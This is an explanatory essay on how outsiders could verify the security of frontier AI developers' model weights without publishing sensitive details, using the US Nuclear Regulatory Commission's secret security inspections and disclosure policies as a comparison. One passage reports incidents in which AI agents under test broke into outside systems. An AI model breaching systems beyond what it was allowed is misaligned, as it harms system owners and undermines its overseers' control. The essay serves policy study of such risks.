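# Verifying AI Developers' Security Without Publishing It: What Nuclear Secrecy Can and Cannot Teach

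## What is being protected, and why not publish the checks?

Verifying the security of AI developers means establishing, from evidence, whether the companies that build the most capable AI models guard those models as well as they claim. In AI policy, these companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. A stolen model could do harm well beyond the company that lost it, but outsiders have no easy way to check how well it is protected. A full public account of a company's defences would also help thieves and foreign intelligence services, while with no account at all the public has only the company's word. American nuclear regulators have faced the same difficulty for decades. US law forbids people who hold certain unclassified nuclear security details, called Safeguards Information, from disclosing them without authority.

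### Model weights and what a thief gains

The most important thing for a frontier developer to guard is its model weights. A model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a design, called the architecture, and a vast set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. The final weights can be stored as a file, which takes up terabytes for the largest models.

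*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains that a model's weights matter more than the other things a developer might lose because they are the product of all its expensive data, research and computing. Estimates cited by RAND put the computing at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Somebody who copies the weights avoids these expenses, but still needs the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might infer it from them. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. In a letter to nine AI companies, published in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley compared such a theft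 to taking a finished product, and ordinary industrial espionage to taking a blueprint.

A thief also escapes the developer's control. Ordinary customers have no access to the weights and instead send requests to a copy on machines the developer controls, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and fix faults quickly. The developer can do none of this with a stolen copy running on someone else's computers. The thief can also train the model further to remove the refusals the developer trained into it.

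Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice the theft. The owner also cannot get the file back in any useful sense, because whoever has one copy can make more. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made this point about models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. According to Axios, in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), he has argued that these developers lose the ability to revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. eWeek, in *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*, quoted him as saying that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". Critics have pointed out that Amodei sells closed models and has a commercial interest in that debate, but stolen weights cannot be withdrawn either. RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day had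 leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports on a Meta model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

A developer cannot keep the file offline, because a model earns money only while it is answering requests online. The file's size helps the defence a little, since terabytes are slow to move and an alert company has some chance of noticing the transfer.

### The five security levels

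How well a company must guard its weights depends on who is trying to take them. Most people in the field now discuss this using a scale introduced in the RAND report, with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples of that attacker | A measure that enters at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login |
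| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on a low-priority job | Weights only on servers, never on staff computers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level attackers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
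| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations such a state cares about most | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND's researchers built the scale from interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies. They first listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from password guessing through bribery to armed break-in. The experts then judged, on a scale of 1 to 5, how feasible each was for each class of attacker. A defence against a particular attack went into the lowest level whose attacker had a realistic chance of carrying that attack out, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The researchers made further adjustments by consultation, and they described the result as a rough guide to be adapted. They disclaimed any intention of writing a compliance standard, and they left open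 which models need which level. (RAND has since gone further for one level, with a list of 262 controls in *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026).)

The definitions are cautiously worded. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to". A security level is therefore a forecast about an attack that may never come, and an inspector can confirm that every listed measure is in place but not that the forecast is correct. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. So qualified, honest reviewers might reach different verdicts at the levels that matter most for national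 security.

### What outsiders know

Lisa Thiergart said in the talk *Security*, which the research organisation FAR.AI put online, that developers' levels on the scale are not publicly stated anywhere. She estimated that most frontier developers had about finished SL2 and were working towards SL3, and that some of the most advanced had perhaps started on parts of SL4. This is a specialist's informed guess, but the talk has no visible date, so the estimate may be old.

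Members of Congress are not obviously better placed. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of Alexandra Alper's Reuters story, reports that he asked for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the weights, and for information on the companies' defences. Khanna argued that a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity by stealing an advanced model, and that China could wipe out the American lead by stealing one. He added that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of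 firms. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Khanna's first request is harder to answer than it looks, because a company could honestly report no thefts after suffering one it had not detected. Alper noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese firms training their own models on the outputs of American ones. This practice, called distillation, produces an imitation and does not require a break-in. Few thefts of the weights themselves are known. That is mildly reassuring at best, because sophisticated intruders usually go undetected for years, and the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

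In April, Grassley and Senator Jim Banks sent nine questions to nine companies. They asked, among other things, whether each company believed it could robustly secure its weights against Chinese attackers, and how it would notify the government if it suspected a theft. None of the nine appears to have published its answers. By August, Banks (2026) was asking how hard it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful models that companies had not yet disclosed.

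Congress did get replies this year on a related subject, the incidents in which AI agents under test broke into outside systems. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Rep. Greg Casar said that both companies had sent some information but that neither had met the standard of openness he and dozens of colleagues had asked for. Senator Josh Hawley, whose subcommittee is examining the July breach of the model-hosting site Hugging Face, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had "redacted many important details", according to the Reuters report *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Both men have political reasons to complain, and some of the redactions may well have been proper, but a reader of the redacted text can't tell whether they were.

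### The case for secrecy, premise by premise

Developers have a serious argument for withholding details of their defences. They can argue that some details help attackers and that outsiders cannot judge which ones, so details should go only to vetted readers. RAND endorsed something close to the first half of this argument when it wrote that AI companies hold "significant context and information that they cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally". Its SL4 benchmark requires companies to designate the sensitive details of their weight security.

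The first premise is true only of some details, and it holds best for facts that are specific to one company and slow to change. RAND's report is a public list of attacks and countermeasures, and RAND evidently thought that defenders would gain more from it than thieves. Cryptographers have worked since the nineteenth century on the principle that a good cipher stays safe when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A company is harder to protect this way because it has cleaners, contractors, old servers and a staff directory. An attacker who learns which supplier maintains the door locks saves weeks of reconnaissance.

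The second premise, that a stranger cannot tell a harmless detail from a dangerous one, is plausible because attackers combine small facts. A journalist might see no harm in mentioning a forgotten test machine, but if it holds a spare copy of the weights, good security everywhere else won't protect them. It does not follow that the company should decide alone what to withhold, because most of the people who know enough to judge could be embarrassed by disclosure. A company that has skimped on security will give the same explanation for a blacked-out paragraph as one with sound reasons for discretion.

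The conclusion also requires readers who are competent, independent and able to keep a secret, and the two premises do not establish that such readers exist. Each additional reader is another person whom a spy can bribe or deceive, and RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a threat. Even where the argument succeeds, it is a reason to withhold the details, but not the result of the vetted readers' work.

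### Four things that may need hiding

Security information includes the standard a company must meet, how the company tries to meet it, the weaknesses a reviewer found, and the verdict on whether the company meets the standard overall. Much of the confusion over secrecy comes from treating these as a single thing. The case for secrecy varies considerably among them, as can be seen by considering who may copy the weights.

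Suppose the standard requires that only people whose work demands it can reach the weights, and that a second person must approve any copy. Publishing that rule would tell attackers almost nothing new, because RAND recommended much the same in 2024. It would also let outsiders object if the rule is too lax, which matters because experts disagree about what it should be. Some told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Secrecy makes more sense for a rule that fixes the exact size of the attack a defender must defeat, because an attacker who read it would know how large an attack to mount.

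The implementation is the list of people with access, the system that records their approvals and the make of the device they log in with. The case for keeping these secret is strong, since an attacker could use the list to choose people to bribe, blackmail or impersonate. Whether it is safe to publish only the number of people depends partly on how small that number is. Grassley and Banks asked how many people have privileged access to the weights and how that number has changed, and it is hard to see how the answer would help a foreign intelligence service. They also asked how many of those people are Chinese nationals, which is more sensitive. The senators cited reports that Beijing puts pressure on Chinese citizens abroad who work on frontier AI, and if the answer were two, colleagues and spies could probably identify both.

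Suppose a reviewer finds that a former contractor can still copy the weights. While the contractor's account is open, this is the most dangerous fact in the review to publish, and the reviewer should withhold it. Once the company closes the account, publishing the weakness would mainly embarrass the company, unless the mistake is likely to recur or other companies have made it. Secrecy about weaknesses should therefore have an end date, though secrecy about names rarely should.

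The remaining item is the verdict, for example that the company does or does not control copying to the standard of SL3. An attacker learns little from a favourable verdict. An unfavourable one identifies the company as an easy target, which is a reason to give it some time to fix the problems before publication. But that is a weak reason to keep the verdict secret permanently, because it is the only one of the four items that customers, legislators and the public need.

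A reader who sees only the verdict "meets SL3" can't check it against the access list, the test results or the faults that the reviewer found. The reader must decide whether to believe it, knowing that the company wants a favorable verdict and that the reviewer could be careless, unduly influenced by the company, or wrong. How can people who aren't allowed to see the evidence have good grounds for believing the verdict?

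## How is the security of American nuclear plants checked in secret?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, checks their security itself. Its inspectors study a plant's confidential security plan, stage a mock attack on the site and make the operator fix the weaknesses they find. Outsiders get the general rules, a short letter about most inspections and yearly totals. They have to trust the agency instead of the company, and how much they should trust it depends on how thorough the private checks are and how much the agency reveals about the results.

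### From the licence to the penalty

A company needs an NRC licence to run a reactor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites* requires each licensee to protect its site against sabotage, theft of nuclear material, or both. The NRC has power over licensees because it can modify, suspend or revoke their licences. A closed plant goes through security inspections before it restarts. The NRC's annual *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, covering 2025, describes new guidance for these inspections, introduced in the year that the Palisades plant in Michigan returned to operational status.

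The required strength of a site's defences depends on the design basis threat, the attack that its guards must be able to defeat. (RAND's security levels are similar, since each is defined by an attacker.) Every power plant must defend against radiological sabotage, an attack that damages the reactor core or the spent fuel and could release radiation. Two fuel factories in Virginia and Tennessee that handle highly enriched uranium must also be able to stop thieves from taking it.

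Anyone can read the rule, which has been in the Code of Federal Regulations since 1979. It lists the kinds of attack a plant must withstand: violent assault, attack by stealth, and deception, including diversionary actions. The NRC calls this a "general description" of the attackers. The details, including the exact size of the attacks, are in a separate adversary characteristics document that the public may not see.

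Congress gave the public another clue in 2005, when it ordered the NRC to revise the design basis threat and listed what the agency had to consider. The list in the U.S. Code includes several coordinated teams, help from employees, suicide attackers, large explosives, and approaches by air and water. The NRC's 2007 rule, *Design Basis Threat*, completed the revision and applied to licensees generally requirements similar to those it had imposed by order in April 2003. Since the NRC only had to consider the listed dangers, the list doesn't prove that a plant must be able to defeat any particular one.

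The licensee turns the threat into a plan for its own site. It starts from its target sets, which are the smallest combinations of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the core or drain the cooling water from the spent fuel. It then writes a physical security plan, a contingency plan for responding to attacks and a training plan for the guards. The NRC approves the plans, and its inspectors later check that the plant follows them. In 2025 the inspectors also completed 53 reviews of plan changes and reported no findings.

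In 2025, NRC inspectors followed 11 procedures for routine security inspections of power plants, on subjects such as access control, alarm performance, guard training, fitness for duty, cybersecurity and accounting for nuclear material. Each quarter the licensee also reports how much of the time its intrusion detection systems were available, and inspectors regularly check that the data are accurate.

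Inspectors usually grade faults at power plants by colour. Green means very low significance, White low to moderate, Yellow substantial and Red high. At the fuel factories, the NRC instead uses severity levels, which run from IV, the least serious, to I. It also uses these levels at power plants when a violation was wilful, had actual consequences or got in the way of the agency's oversight.

### The mock attack

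Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to test, at least once every three years, whether the guards at facilities it selects could defeat the design basis threat. The NRC applies this requirement to every power plant and both fuel factories. The tests must include force-on-force exercises, in which mock attackers fight the facility's guards.

Inspectors begin by walking the site and learning where the defenders take up position. They run tabletop drills on a model of the plant and discuss what police and emergency officials would do. They also read the security procedures and earlier inspection reports. Active-duty members of US Special Operations Command then help them write attack scenarios aimed at the security plan's likely weaknesses. The test is demanding in that its designers know more about the site than most real attackers would.

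In the exercise, the mock attackers try to reach and simulate destroying enough safety equipment that its loss would damage the core or the spent fuel. At the fuel factories, the scenario may be a theft. Electronic equipment takes the place of gunfire and explosives. The plant keeps its normal guard force on duty and uses a second force for the exercise, so those defenders know that a test is under way. An inspection normally includes two exercises.

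The attackers could spoil the test by not trying hard enough. Under section 170D, the NRC must reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the result. In 2004 the NRC answered concerns on this point by stating that the mock attackers would have no part in evaluating the exercise, and that it would deal promptly with any who did not perform rigorously. (Critics were not satisfied, and the next section takes up their case.)

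The NRC rates each exercise as effective, marginal, ineffective or indeterminate. An exercise is effective if the defenders carry out their strategy in line with the approved plan and the NRC's requirements. It is marginal if they protect the target set as a whole but the attackers first simulate destroying part of it. It is ineffective if the licensee fails to show that it can carry out its strategy as the plan and the rules require. It is indeterminate if something abnormal, such as a serious failure in running the exercise, skews the result too much to judge.

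By law the NRC must ensure that a licensee corrects any material defect that weakens its defences against the design basis threat. Until a permanent repair is done, the NRC makes the licensee put in place temporary measures that give equivalent protection, such as extra armed staff, according to its letter accompanying the 2025 results (NRC, 2026). For a Green finding, the matter ends with the correction. A worse grade, or a run of findings, can lead to extra inspections and ultimately an order to shut the plant. The NRC can also issue a notice of violation, impose a fine, or change the licence by order.

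### Safeguards Information

Congress created the legal basis for this secrecy in 1980, when it added section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act. The section covers information that specifically identifies a licensee's or applicant's detailed security measures, its detailed procedures for controlling and accounting for nuclear material, or the location of certain equipment vital to safety. For the section to apply, the NRC must also determine that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause significant harm to public health and safety or to national security, by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage.

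Section 147 also limits the agency's power. The NRC may apply only the minimum restrictions needed, and whenever it issues a regulation or order under the section, it must justify the restrictions to Congress and propose alternatives. Until May 2000 it also had to report to Congress every quarter on how it was using the power, but a general law on government reports ended that duty. The NRC can't use the section to keep information from the authorised committees of Congress, and courts can review its decisions.

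The agency's regulations fill in the detail. Under section 73.21 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information*, everyone who produces, receives or acquires such information must have a system for protecting it. Section 73.22 of the Code of Federal Regulations lists the contents of the category for power reactors and other sensitive sites:

- the complete physical security plan, the contingency plan and the guard training plan
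- drawings and alarm layouts, if members of the public could not easily discern what they show
- patrol routes, duress codes, lock combinations and passwords
- lists of the equipment that the plant treats as vital
- the size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack
- the adversary characteristics document
- the parts of inspection reports that describe the security system in detail or disclose uncorrected weaknesses

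A fence that is visible from the road is not secret, even if it appears on a plan. Schedules for particular shipments of nuclear material leave the protected category 10 days after the last shipment in the series. The NRC may disclose a security weakness once the licensee has corrected it, but only after considering whether readers could spot trends and whether other plants have similar systems.

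A person who wants access to Safeguards Information needs an established "need to know", an FBI criminal history check, and a background check or other approved means of showing that he or she is trustworthy and reliable. Passing the checks does not give anyone general access. The NRC exempts some people from the checks because of their jobs. *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008), the agency's revised rule, lists officials involved in security planning and emergency response, members of Congress who request the information for oversight, certain state inspectors, and certain foreign representatives. The NRC reasoned that fingerprinting these people first could delay oversight or an emergency response.

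People outside government can see the material too. Licensees' staff and contractors see what their work requires, and someone taking part in an NRC hearing, such as a local opponent of a licence, can ask for access. The document's originator decides whether that person needs to know, unless NRC staff also have the document, in which case they decide. The officer presiding over the hearing settles disputes. This allows an opponent of the plant, after vetting, to examine evidence that the public can't see.

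Safeguards Information is unclassified, but according to the NRC's 2008 rule, people handle it more like classified information than like ordinary confidential business papers. They must mark every page, lock up unattended documents, and process them on computers cut off from open networks. A private company writes the security plan, and guards, suppliers and local police need parts of it. Unusually, Section 147 makes "any person", licensee or not, liable to civil fines for violating the regulations, and a wilful violation is a felony. The duty of secrecy continues after someone leaves the job, whereas a former guard could pass the plan on without breaking the rule if the duty came only with the licence. As worded, the duty would also cover a journalist who received a leaked plan, although the wording doesn't settle how a court would treat such a case.

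The NRC also withholds material that is not Safeguards Information. Inspection results that don't describe a plant's defences in detail mostly belong to a lower category, sensitive unclassified information, which the agency withholds under exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC has much more discretion over this category, and most of what changed in 2004 came from how it used that discretion.

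### How publication stopped in 2004 and partly resumed in 2006

Before 2004, the NRC published security findings and performance data for individual plants on its website, alongside their safety results. On 29 March 2004, the commissioners who head the agency told their staff to keep assessing security but to publish none of the results. The agency announced the policy on 4 August. In a revised press release that September, the NRC (2004) said it would no longer make inspection results public when it issued them, but would still give relevant information to state officials, local police and other federal agencies.

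The campaign group Public Citizen asked what act or information had prompted the change. Tracy (2004), the head of the NRC's nuclear security division, replied by citing the threat since September 11, 2001, and wrote that the agency had concluded in hindsight that much of what it used to publish could help attackers. He named no incident in which published information had helped one. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2008), an advocacy group critical of the agency, later pointed out that NRC staff had reviewed the same data after the 2001 attacks and judged them safe to publish. The commissioners may have had good reasons to disagree with their staff, but they did not publish those reasons.

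Tracy also confirmed in the letter that the withheld results were neither classified nor Safeguards Information. The NRC left the older results, up to the first quarter of 2004, online. Tracy explained that the agency had already released them, and that they should be less useful to an attacker because they were old and the faults had been corrected. The same reasoning seems to support publishing later findings once they are old and the plants have fixed the problems.

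The commissioners asked for options in August 2005. Reyes (2006), in *Public Disclosure Options Within the Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process*, set them out. Luis Reyes was the agency's executive director for operations, and he acknowledged that members of the public had complained about the lack of information and that secrecy was making it hard for the NRC to meet its own goal of openness. He considered four courses:

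| Option | What the public would see | Staff's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 2004 policy | No results for individual plants | Might strike the wrong balance between openness and secrecy |
| Letter with a standard sentence | That an inspection took place and the plant complied by the end of it; the NRC would neither confirm nor deny any faults | Reveals almost nothing about performance |
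| Letter that discloses findings | Whether inspectors found faults, in which broad area, and that the plant had corrected them or compensated for them | Gives a potential terrorist more information |
| Redacted reports after permanent repairs | More detail about the site, several months later | Costly, and of marginal value once redacted |

Reyes recommended the letter that discloses findings. He expected it to give companies an extra reason to improve, which a letter that neither confirmed nor denied findings could hardly do. The staff would withhold any letter about a weakness that an attacker could still exploit, and release it only after inspectors had verified the permanent repair. They estimated that about 160 letters a year would require one more full-time employee, compared with six for the redacted reports.

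Cost was one objection to redacted reports. Another was that a weakness corrected at one plant might still exist, undetected, at others. For this reason, internal guidance from 2005 generally advised against releasing information about corrected weaknesses, although the regulation in force at the time allowed the NRC to do so. This is a better argument than a general appeal to the threat, but it weakens as the other plants are checked.

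On 4 April 2006 the commissioners approved the recommendation. The NRC (2006) announced that future cover letters would indicate whether inspectors had found security problems, and that the plant had corrected or compensated for any problems found, but would not describe them. The agency's online summary now also shows, for each power plant, whether a security finding was Green or worse than Green, but not whether it was White, Yellow or Red. An outsider can therefore learn that a named plant had a significant security problem without learning what it was or exactly how serious it was.

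### The annual report

The commissioners' decision of March 2004 also called for an annual report on the mock attacks, with a classified version for Congress and an unclassified one for the public. Congress made such a report compulsory in 2005, in section 170D. The report on 2025, which went to Congress on 16 June 2026, has a public part that gives totals and a part withheld from the public that gives details of each finding. The NRC reported that nothing for 2025 was classified, whereas its report on 2006 had an addendum marked Confidential.

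The 2023 edition, the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*, allows a comparison:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security inspections | 184 | 162 |
| at power plants | 173 | 156 |
| at fuel factories | 11 | 6 |
| Findings | 168 | 64 |
| Green | 161 | 57 |
| Worse than Green | 2 | 0 |
| Severity level IV | 5 | 5 |
| Worse than severity level IV | 0 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity findings (included above) | 94 | 41 |
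| Force-on-force inspections | 18 | 18 |
| Exercises completed | 35 | 33 |
| Effective | 33 | 30 |
| Marginal | 0 | 1 |
| Indeterminate | 1 | 0 |
| Ineffective | 1 | 2 |

(One passage of the 2025 edition gives 162 as the number of inspections at power plants alone. Its own tables and the covering letter show that the right number is 156.)

Findings fell by 62 per cent between the two years, while inspections fell by only 12 per cent. A lapse in government funding halted routine inspections from 1 October to 12 November 2025, which helps explain why there were fewer inspections but not why inspectors found so much less in each one. The NRC attributed the fall since 2024 largely to fewer findings in cybersecurity, access control and equipment, and to its shift towards inspections that concentrate on risk and performance. The list of areas shows where findings fell but not why. The shift in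 method could explain the fall, but then the number of findings would partly reflect how the NRC inspects plants as well as how secure they are.

Inspectors completed the access control procedure 54 times in 2023 and 53 times in 2025, yet their findings fell from 16 to 3. The plants may have improved. But in June 2025 the NRC told inspectors to examine only the minimum number of samples their procedures require, though they could examine more at plants that performed badly. In the same period, it extended a procedure for resolving issues of very low significance to cover security matters. Either change could have lowered the count even if a plant's security stayed the same, and the published totals don't show how much of the drop each explanation accounts for.

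A high count of findings can also mislead. In both years, cybersecurity accounted for more findings than all the other areas combined. But the NRC added cybersecurity to its routine inspections only in 2022, so the high count may mainly reflect that these inspections are new. The NRC expects the number to fall as the plants' programmes mature.

The exercise results are steadier. From 2018 to 2025 the NRC counted eight ineffective exercises, with no more than two in any year. It graded every resulting finding Green, meaning very low significance, which is surprising because an outsider might expect a failed defence to count for more. The NRC publishes the grade but not the reasoning. It also does not explain publicly why 18 inspections in 2023, at two exercises each, produced 35 exercises instead of 36 when none were cancelled. In the 2025 edition, it attributes the three missing exercises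 to bad weather and the funding lapse.

Readers can conclude from this that the NRC visited the plants, that it graded most of the faults it recorded as minor, and that the defenders usually passed the mock attacks, but not which plants had the faults or what they were. The two violations worse than severity level IV could have been anything from moderate to serious, and the two ineffective exercises could have happened at one plant or two. Readers also can't tell from the totals whether any particular plant got better or worse at fighting off attackers, because 2023 and 2025 were the first and last years of a three-year cycle and their exercises mostly tested different sites.

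The biggest gap in the public figures is that they don't show how strong the mock attackers were. In 2025 the defenders did well in 30 of 33 exercises, or 91 per cent, which would be impressive against a large, well-armed team but worrying against a handful of men with pistols. Only someone who has read the adversary characteristics document can judge how good that result is.

Comparisons with later years will be harder still. In 2026 the commissioners approved a plan to cut the 11 routine security procedures for power plants to four, with the stated aim of covering all the key subjects at lower cost. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to stop running its own force-on-force exercises and instead observe a single exercise run by the licensee. The licensee will then have more say in how hard the test is, so a fall in the number of ineffective exercises could come from better guards or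 from easier attacks.

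## Did secret nuclear oversight work, and how could outsiders tell?

Secret nuclear oversight seems to have worked in part. Guards at American nuclear plants defeat mock attackers far more often now than they did in the 1990s, and even a leading critic of the NRC accepts that security has improved. But the bad results of the 1990s became a public issue only after newspapers reported a dispute inside the agency. Under changes approved in 2026, the NRC will stop declaring whether the guards won or lost.

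### The tests of the 1990s

The NRC has led mock attacks on power plants since 1991 (Gardner, Reuters, 2026). In its first programme, the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation, the agency chose the scenarios, supplied the attackers and took advice from Special Forces contractors. By 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of them, the guards failed to stop the attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown.

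These figures come from Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*. Edwin Lyman is a physicist who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). He has pressed the NRC for tougher security for more than two decades, so he is not a neutral source. The NRC (1998) confirms the first figure, since it stated that 11 facilities had not yet been evaluated, which leaves 57. The count of 27 failures, a rate of 47 per cent, is Lyman's own.

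A failed drill did not prove that a real gang could have caused a meltdown, because the attackers had expert help and a fight with laser guns is artificial. But Lyman writes that the owners had strengthened their security before the drills, so an ordinary night shift might have done worse.

The programme was tiny, with three men and a budget of $90,000 a year, according to its leader, a former Navy SEAL called David Orrik (*U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants*, Los Angeles Times, 3 November 1998). The NRC ended the drills on 30 September according to the newspaper, and in the summer according to Lyman. Lyman says this happened because the results embarrassed the industry, which lobbied to close the programme instead of fixing the problems.

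The agency denied that it had relaxed its standards. In a statement on 4 November, the NRC (1998) called the press reports misleading because they ignored its continuing inspections and the plants' own compliance programmes. Those inspections had some value, but confirming that guards are trained and alarms work does not show whether the guards would defeat an attacker.

Orrik had already objected inside the agency in August by filing a Differing Professional View, a formal staff dissent that several colleagues endorsed. The NRC's *Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View* names him alongside three staff members from a regional office. Senior managers refused to reverse the decision, and the dissenters took their concerns to the press.

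On 10 November, a week after the Los Angeles Times story, the NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, ordered the tests to resume at once, starting with the 11 untested plants. The agency attributed the decision to "a series of internal briefings and discussions". That may be true, but the internal argument had gone on since August without changing anything. Edward Markey, then a congressman from Massachusetts, also sent the NRC questions about the tests, and Jackson answered them in detail in a letter of 3 May 1999.

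The plant owners and their lobby, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), then proposed that each plant run its own exercises while the NRC watched. In a second dissent, Orrik called this a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman believes the NRC was about to adopt the plan when the attacks of September 2001 made weaker security politically unpopular. The agency suspended the mock attacks while it reviewed its security rules, and resumed them in a new form in November 2004. Markey pushed for a law requiring the exercises every three years, and Congress passed it in 2005.

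### Better guards or easier tests?

Lyman accepts that the plants have improved significantly since the 1990s, which carries some weight because it doesn't help his campaign. He says that five to ten per cent still fail each year, which is close to the NRC's own figure for 2025, when 2 of 33 exercises, or 6 per cent, were ineffective. He also writes that the NRC increased the assumed size of the attacking force after 2001, which would mean that the guards did better against a harder test.

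Lyman adds that over the past decade, industry pressure has led the NRC to undo some of the tightening. Outsiders can't judge how much of today's pass rate this explains, because the size of the attacking force is secret.

NRC staff, who run the exercises, wrote in background material for the commissioners in February 2026 that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't readily see in security plans, even at plants that have been through several rounds. For example, inspectors have told plants to improve how guards move and identify targets, so that guards are less likely to shoot one another.

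One weakness is that the industry helps supply the mock attackers. Critics complained in 2004, when the NEI hired Wackenhut, a security company that also guarded many of the plants. Today the NEI manages one of the two mock attack teams, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other.

The NRC guards against collusion in three ways. It uses an attack team separate from the plant's staff and has its inspectors and military advisers supervise that team. It provides standard laser equipment through the Department of Energy, and it writes the scenarios with little input from the plant. These protections may well be enough, but readers can't tell from the published totals whether the attackers tried hard. None of the three protections applies when the NRC only observes an exercise that a plant runs for itself.

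The NRC's general grades for reactors are even less informative about security. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 90 of the 95 reactors in the NRC's oversight programme earned the highest of five categories for safety and security in 2025, and the other five earned the second highest. Until this year's changes, a plant whose guards lost a mock attack received only a Green finding, so it could stay in the top category.

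### An audit of the cybersecurity inspectors

Cybersecurity inspections are the part of nuclear oversight closest to AI security, because inspectors examine networks and access controls instead of fences. The inspector general of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an internal watchdog that publishes its audits, reviewed these inspections in June 2026. Its *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) assessed whether the programme was robust and able to adapt to new threats.

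Each plant must follow a cybersecurity plan that the NRC has accepted. The guidance for these plans lists 147 controls, and 54 of the 55 operating plants based theirs on an NEI template. Before a visit, inspectors ask for documents in three rounds. Two inspectors, helped by contractors, then spend a combined total of about 70 hours on site over one week. Afterwards, staff from headquarters and the regional offices discuss the results in a forum, and the region that did the inspection may change or drop a finding.

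The auditors interviewed inspectors, managers and contractors, surveyed plant operators and analysed inspection records. In August 2025 they watched an inspection at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania. They called the inspection programme "fundamentally robust and adaptive to emerging cyber threats". They used "robust" to mean that it had qualified inspectors, sound procedures and enough resources. They did not try to break into a plant's systems, so their praise does not extend to the plants' defences.

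The auditors also found faults that the annual totals could not have shown. From January 2022 to September 2025, inspectors recorded 339 deficiencies across 73 of the controls. Some operators complained that the guidance was vague and that inspectors interpreted it differently, and at Beaver Valley the auditors watched the operator and the inspectors disagree over how to evaluate particular controls. The NRC has issued no detailed guidance to settle such disputes, and it doesn't record the discussions in which operators learn what it expects. The number of findings therefore depends partly on who inspects the plant.

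The NRC has 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors, eight of whom have less than a year's experience. Its contract with outside specialists included quarterly training sessions for inspectors, but the agency had never asked for them. It sent 64 per cent of 109 initial document requests after the standard deadline of 120 days before the visit.

The report is public and has no visible redactions. It names Beaver Valley and gives staff numbers and totals by type of problem, but it doesn't describe any plant's weaknesses. It shows that auditors can publish a good deal about the quality of secret inspections without helping an attacker.

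The audit's emphasis is odd, though. Four of its nine recommendations concern how staff record their working hours, and much of the rest would make inspections clearer and less burdensome for operators. Someone who lives near a plant and wants to know whether the inspectors miss things would learn little from it. The auditors did note that new problems keep emerging at every site, even though the number of findings has fallen. From 2026 the NRC will inspect each plant's cybersecurity every three years instead of every two, with one contractor on the team instead of two.

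### The changes of 2026

The longer interval is part of a wider reduction in security inspections. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut unnecessary burdens on the industry. The NRC staff responded on security with *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (SECY-26-0015, 2026), which would reduce routine security inspections from 287 hours a year per plant to between 149 and 170.

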